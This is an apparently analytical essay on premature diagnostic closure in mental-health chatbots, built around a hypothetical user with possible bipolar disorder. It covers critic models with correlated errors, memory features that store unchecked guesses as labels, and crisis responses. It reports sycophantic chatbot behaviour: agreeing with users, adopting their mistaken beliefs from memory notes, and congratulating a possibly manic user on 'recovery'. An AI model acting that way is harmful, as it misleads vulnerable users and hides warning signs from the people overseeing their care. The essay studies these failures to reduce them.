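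The arithmetic for a question that could count against the leading idea is the same whether a clinician or a chatbot asks it, but the answer may separate the explanations less well in a chat. The earlier example assumed that 70% of people with bipolar disorder would say yes to a question about high energy. But Dana remembers her ten days as a good time, and others may remember theirs the same way. Suppose only 30% of people with the disorder say yes to a chatbot, along with the same 10% of people without it. A yes then raises the probability of bipolar disorder from 20% to 43%, and a no lowers it to 16% instead of 8%.

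A tool that stopped considering bipolar disorder after that one "no" would have closed too early, even though it had asked a good question. It could ask again later in different words. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites user studies in which people started sharing personal thoughts with chatbots only after they came to trust them. The paper is about long-term support, where a tool has time to ask more than once.

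A written record helps by keeping guesses labelled as guesses, a label that was lost in the notes on the man with the brain tumour. The contents of the record should matter at least as much for a chatbot, which works from text. But one model in the simulated psychiatric interviews had a running list of diagnoses and still narrowed it to depression. The record probably also needs to state, for each alternative diagnosis, which finding would be a reason to reconsider it. Zhang and colleagues could add that finding to the evidence CCDWiki stores for each hypothesis.

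Scheduled symptom measures have the strongest evidence in people, though the average benefit is small. Software can easily send a questionnaire every week, but in the human trials a therapist read the scores. A poor score is useless if the chatbot continues with the same plan. The tool would also have to ask about sleep and energy, because Dana's depression score would improve if she entered another high period.

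### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

A critic helps only if it is right when the first model is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose a chatbot and its critic would each miss bipolar disorder in 25% of the people who have it. Both would miss it in about 6% of those people if their errors were unrelated (ρ = 0), and in 13% if ρ were 0.36.

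Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple true-or-false claims and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. For these figures, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the shared misses only from 13% to 11%. Keeping it at 0.36 but choosing a critic that misses 10% would reduce them to 7%. A more accurate critic can therefore help more than one from a different company.

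The measured results were similar. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9%, compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs). The tests didn't include clinical conversations, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

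Adding more models has a similar limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models and found that it provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

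Combining models may help less with open questions than with multiple-choice ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, reports almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. When models had to write their own answers to questions from one of the same science tests, no model answered some of the questions correctly. Part of this difference is luck, because with 67 models and a few options, at least one model will probably guess correctly. But a conversation about low mood is an open question, and if no model suggests bipolar disorder, choosing among their answers can't help.

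An AI critic can also lose its independence if it sees the doctor's diagnoses before analysing the case. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 doctors worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case, and the model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them. When it hadn't, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. The sample is small and the researchers checked this only after noticing it in the transcripts, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

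A critic for Dana's chatbot should therefore read her messages without seeing the chatbot's explanation. That only partly solves the problem, because her messages are answers to the chatbot's questions. If the chatbot has asked only about cancelled evenings, her messages will mostly be about them, so the critic may help most by suggesting a question the chatbot hasn't asked.

Letting models debate doesn't guarantee that they avoid premature closure either. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which several models discuss a medical case. In 98% of cases, the models at some point repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence, which is too common to distinguish good discussions from bad ones. More worryingly, in about 5% of cases the group overruled a member who had the right answer. Discussion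 improved accuracy in some settings, but often lowered it when a single model was already doing well.

People seem to complement models better than other models do. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. Two models were also more likely to settle on the same wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so current models would miss fewer diagnoses, and physicians might catch a smaller share of those misses.

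*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes an audit that could show whether a particular clinic's clinician and model tend to be wrong about the same cases. The two diagnose the same cases separately, and the clinic counts how often both are wrong. In the paper's invented example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.7% of cases, but the clinic finds 1.5%, about twice as many. The same audit would work for a chatbot and its critic.

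But such an audit would need a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest accepting a pair only if shared errors are clearly below 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the rates in their example, a pair with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000. In mental health, the answer key would also be another clinician's judgement, and that clinician might miss the same things.

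### Reflection and agreement

Telling a model to reflect could help it use information from its training that it has overlooked. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bipolar disorder, so asking one to list expected but missing findings might lead it to consider that diagnosis. But extra room to reason hasn't reliably prevented early diagnoses, and reflection adds no facts about Dana, so it may be useful mainly for finding the next question to ask.

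Researchers could test this by giving a model the same conversation three times: with no extra reasoning, with free reasoning, and with an equal amount of reasoning organised into lists of points for and against each explanation. They would count how often the model's next reply includes a question that could distinguish between the explanations.

Asking Dana whether the formulation sounds right is easy, and she may catch a factual mistake. But her agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the tool assigns a 70% probability to the idea that withdrawal keeps her mood low. She has a 90% chance of agreeing if the idea is correct, and still a 75% chance if it is wrong, because it is plausible and she is polite. A yes should raise the tool's estimate only to 74%, but a no should lower it to 48%.

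Her agreement is even weaker evidence if the chatbot has only rephrased her own idea. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a related loop, in which a chatbot brings up personal details from earlier sessions and users affirm them. Few of those details were incorrect, so the users were mostly right to agree, but a chatbot could also repeat a wrong explanation and have users affirm it.

Dana's answers would be more informative if the tool made it easy for her to disagree. It could describe both of Dana's formulations and ask which events fit badly with each, or ask about a time when she saw friends and felt no better. Researchers could find out how strongly a user's agreement supports a formulation by comparing users' answers with separate interviews by clinicians.

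### Checks that need other people

A supervisor hears about the client from outside the conversation, can tell the therapist to change course, and shares responsibility for what happens. An automated reviewer can do some of the reading, but it can't take responsibility for the result, so a person has to. People are easily swayed by a model's explanation, however. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians given incorrect model recommendations were 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate, despite 20 hours of training in AI. A supervising clinician should therefore write down their own explanation of Dana's trouble before seeing the chatbot's.

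Nobody could review every conversation this way. Amoei and colleagues suggest concentrating on cases with warning signs, such as a model that agrees with an unsafe premise or gives different answers on repeated runs. Developers could easily check for inconsistent answers by running Dana's conversation several times. A model can also give the same wrong explanation every time, so the clinician should also read some conversations chosen at random.

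Relatives and direct observation supply facts that may never appear in a chat. Presacan and colleagues note that psychiatrists gather accounts from others and order medical tests to rule out physical illness. The researchers also decided against using the hospital's original diagnoses as their answer key, partly because its doctors had met the patients and might have relied on information missing from the notes. A chatbot has even less information than the notes provide, since it can't see that Dana is pacing or test her thyroid.

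Some of this could change. Dana could invite her sister into a conversation, although the help would then come from her sister. A watch that recorded her sleeping three hours a night would have been better evidence than her memory of a good time. A tool with voice input might also detect fast or slow speech, but it would need testing to show that it could tell illness from excitement.

Chatbots usually get no follow-up on what happened to their users. A doctor who hears a year later that Dana had bipolar disorder can ask the next patient better questions. A chatbot usually gets, at most, a rating at the end of the conversation, and people also give high ratings to replies that just agree with them. Developers could correct a model using the linked health records that Morrin proposes, but people would have to collect the outcomes and decide what they meant.

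### How stored memory turns a guess into a label

Diagnostic momentum depends on a record that outlasts the conversation, and many chatbots now keep one. Suppose Dana writes that she thinks she is depressed, and the system saves "Dana has depression". When she starts a new chat a month later, the system works from that saved line and treats her unchecked guess as part of her history.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked to remember anything. Just over half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. The researchers judged that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had said, but an entry grounded in Dana's words can still preserve her mistake.

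An audit of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan comes closer to showing diagnostic momentum. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's memory turned passing mentions of symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. The audit focused on privacy and used a language model for classification. It doesn't show how many of the stored diagnoses were wrong or whether they changed later advice.

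*MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety test for systems with memory, calls the danger "historical label fixation". In one of its invented scenarios, a user with a record of anxiety reports sleeping little without feeling tired and having bursts of fast talking. The user asks to expand their current coping strategies, and the assistant agrees without considering that these symptoms may be signs of mania.

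Storing a conversation as short notes can make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question. The model saw either the whole conversation or notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from it. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 41.2% with notes from one product, Mem0. On science and medical questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%.

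Bensal and colleagues think the notes kept the user's belief but lost the correction that came with it. The cause of Dana's low mood is a factual question, but she can't look up the answer, so it is hard to say which result applies better to her case. The experiment also tested separate memory products, not the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. When the user accepted the correction, the error rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. A clear retraction seems to reduce these errors, but Dana would first have to know that something needed correcting.

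Developers do give users ways to correct what their systems store. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read a summary, enter corrections and ask what ChatGPT remembers. But the summary may omit details, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. An option called "Don't mention this again" reduces future mentions but doesn't delete the original, so Dana could stop seeing the word "depression" while the chat that produced it stayed in her history. To remove a saved memory completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other copies.

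Claude, by contrast, doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users who turn this storage on see a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive, and they can edit or delete each file. This makes it less likely that a label will be saved without the user noticing. The default also means that an account of Dana's ten days might not carry over to her next conversation, although Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that users can ask Claude to search their old chats.

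Turning memory off therefore has a drawback. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* found that replies without memory asked more open questions, but also relied more often on assumptions with no basis in anything the system could see. Better recall isn't enough either. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures, in which long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. But a system could recall "Dana has depression" perfectly every time even if that conclusion was premature.

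It would be safer to save "On 4 May, Dana said she thinks she is depressed. Nobody has assessed this." This records the date, who made the claim, and that it has not been assessed. The system's own guesses should also be labeled as guesses. *PersistBench* (2026) counts deferring to attributes the system has inferred about a user as a form of sycophancy, though the system may then be agreeing only with its own guess.

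### What tentativeness costs

If Dana writes that she plans to kill herself tonight, the tool should urge her to get immediate help before trying to work out whether she has bipolar disorder. She needs that help whether or not she has it. Suppose urging someone in danger to get immediate help does 50 times as much good as urging someone who is safe does harm. By the threshold formula from earlier, the tool should then urge Dana to get help if the chance that she is in danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. It can take much longer to decide why she feels this way.

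A chatbot can act promptly and still continue the conversation. Morrin cites research in which people did worse after psychotherapy ended early, or lost support when a crisis line call was cut off. That doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm, but it is a reason to give Dana a crisis number, ask whether someone can be with her, and keep replying.

In less urgent conversations, the main drawback may be that people get tired of questions. If 5% of users left after each question, about a quarter would be gone after six. The tool should therefore ask first about whatever could most change its advice, and stop asking when no likely answer would change it. Morrin also warns that users may find frequent safety interruptions intrusive and leave.

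A tool can also withhold help that it could safely give. Getting up at the same time each day and answering her sister's calls are reasonable suggestions under both formulations of Dana's case, but encouraging her to take on as many projects as possible is not. The tool can offer advice that suits both formulations while it asks about her past, and tell her that the advice may change.

Staying open to several explanations can do harm when someone has a delusion. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (Garcia, Chua and Brah, 2025) describes a hypothetical man with paranoid schizophrenia who says that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to go into hiding would be sensible for someone in real danger, but could strengthen his delusion. A reply that seriously weighs the cartel against other possibilities might do the same, because it treats the belief as an open question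 that he and the AI are investigating together.

Garcia and colleagues describe three responses that psychiatrists use: acknowledging how much the belief matters to the patient, testing it against reality, and gently changing the subject. Each can be right for some patients, while playing along is generally harmful. The choice depends partly on tone of voice and other cues that a text chatbot lacks. The chatbot also can't rule out that a man who fears a cartel really is in danger. Without agreeing that the cartel exists, it can still say that this sounds frightening, ask whether he is safe and has slept, and encourage him to contact someone he trusts. It can stay open to explanations of his fear without giving his own explanation an even chance.

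### Dana's three conversations

Suppose first that a chatbot uses none of these practices, and Dana talks to it three times over two months. In the first conversation, she says she can't sleep, avoids her friends and thinks she is depressed. The chatbot agrees that this sounds like depression and suggests one enjoyable activity a day. It saves the note "Dana has depression and wants to be more active". Two weeks later, she says she went out with her sister and felt just as flat. The chatbot replies that progress takes time and suggests a shorter outing.

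By the third conversation, the user is sleeping four hours a night and feels wonderful. She wants help with a loan application for a new business. The saved note describes a depressed woman who wanted to do more, so the chatbot congratulates her on her recovery and starts on the application, which makes sense if the note is right.

With the practices in place, the chatbot begins the first conversation by asking whether she has thought of harming herself. It then asks whether she has ever had several days of high energy with little sleep. She says no to both. Using the figures for a chat, the probability of bipolar disorder falls from 20% to 16%. This is below the 25% threshold for referral in the earlier example, so the chatbot suggests getting up at a regular time and spending one evening with her sister. It records withdrawal as a provisional hypothesis, keeps bipolar disorder on the list,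 and notes that her mood should be better on days when she sees people.

Two weeks later her questionnaire score hasn't changed, and her diary shows no difference between days with company and days without. On the earlier figures, these results lower the chatbot's confidence in the withdrawal hypothesis from 70% to 40%. It asks when she last felt the opposite of flat and what she did, rather than suggesting a shorter outing. She describes the ten days, the nights with three hours' sleep and the money. If people with bipolar disorder are ten times as likely as others to give such an account, the probability that she has it rises from 16% to about 66%.

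The chatbot tells her that this doesn't establish a diagnosis, but that her doctor should hear about it before prescribing an antidepressant. It helps her write a note with the dates and saves her account in her own words. If she turns out to have ordinary depression, the downside is an appointment and some worry.

In the third conversation, Dana has not yet seen the doctor. Her depression score is the best so far, but she is sleeping four hours a night and wants to borrow money. The chatbot compares this with her account of the ten days and doesn't treat the better score as recovery. It asks her to ring the doctor today, not to sign the loan, and to tell her sister how little she is sleeping. Dana may well close the chat, because she feels better than she has in months. Her sister, who rings every evening and can hear how fast Dana is talking, has a better chance of getting her to the doctor.

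This version depends heavily on the question in the second conversation. If Dana had answered it by describing a nice holiday, the chatbot would have had no record of the ten days by the third conversation. It would still have the alternative on its list and a questionnaire that covers sleep, so it might detect that sleeping four hours a night is unusual for someone recovering from depression.
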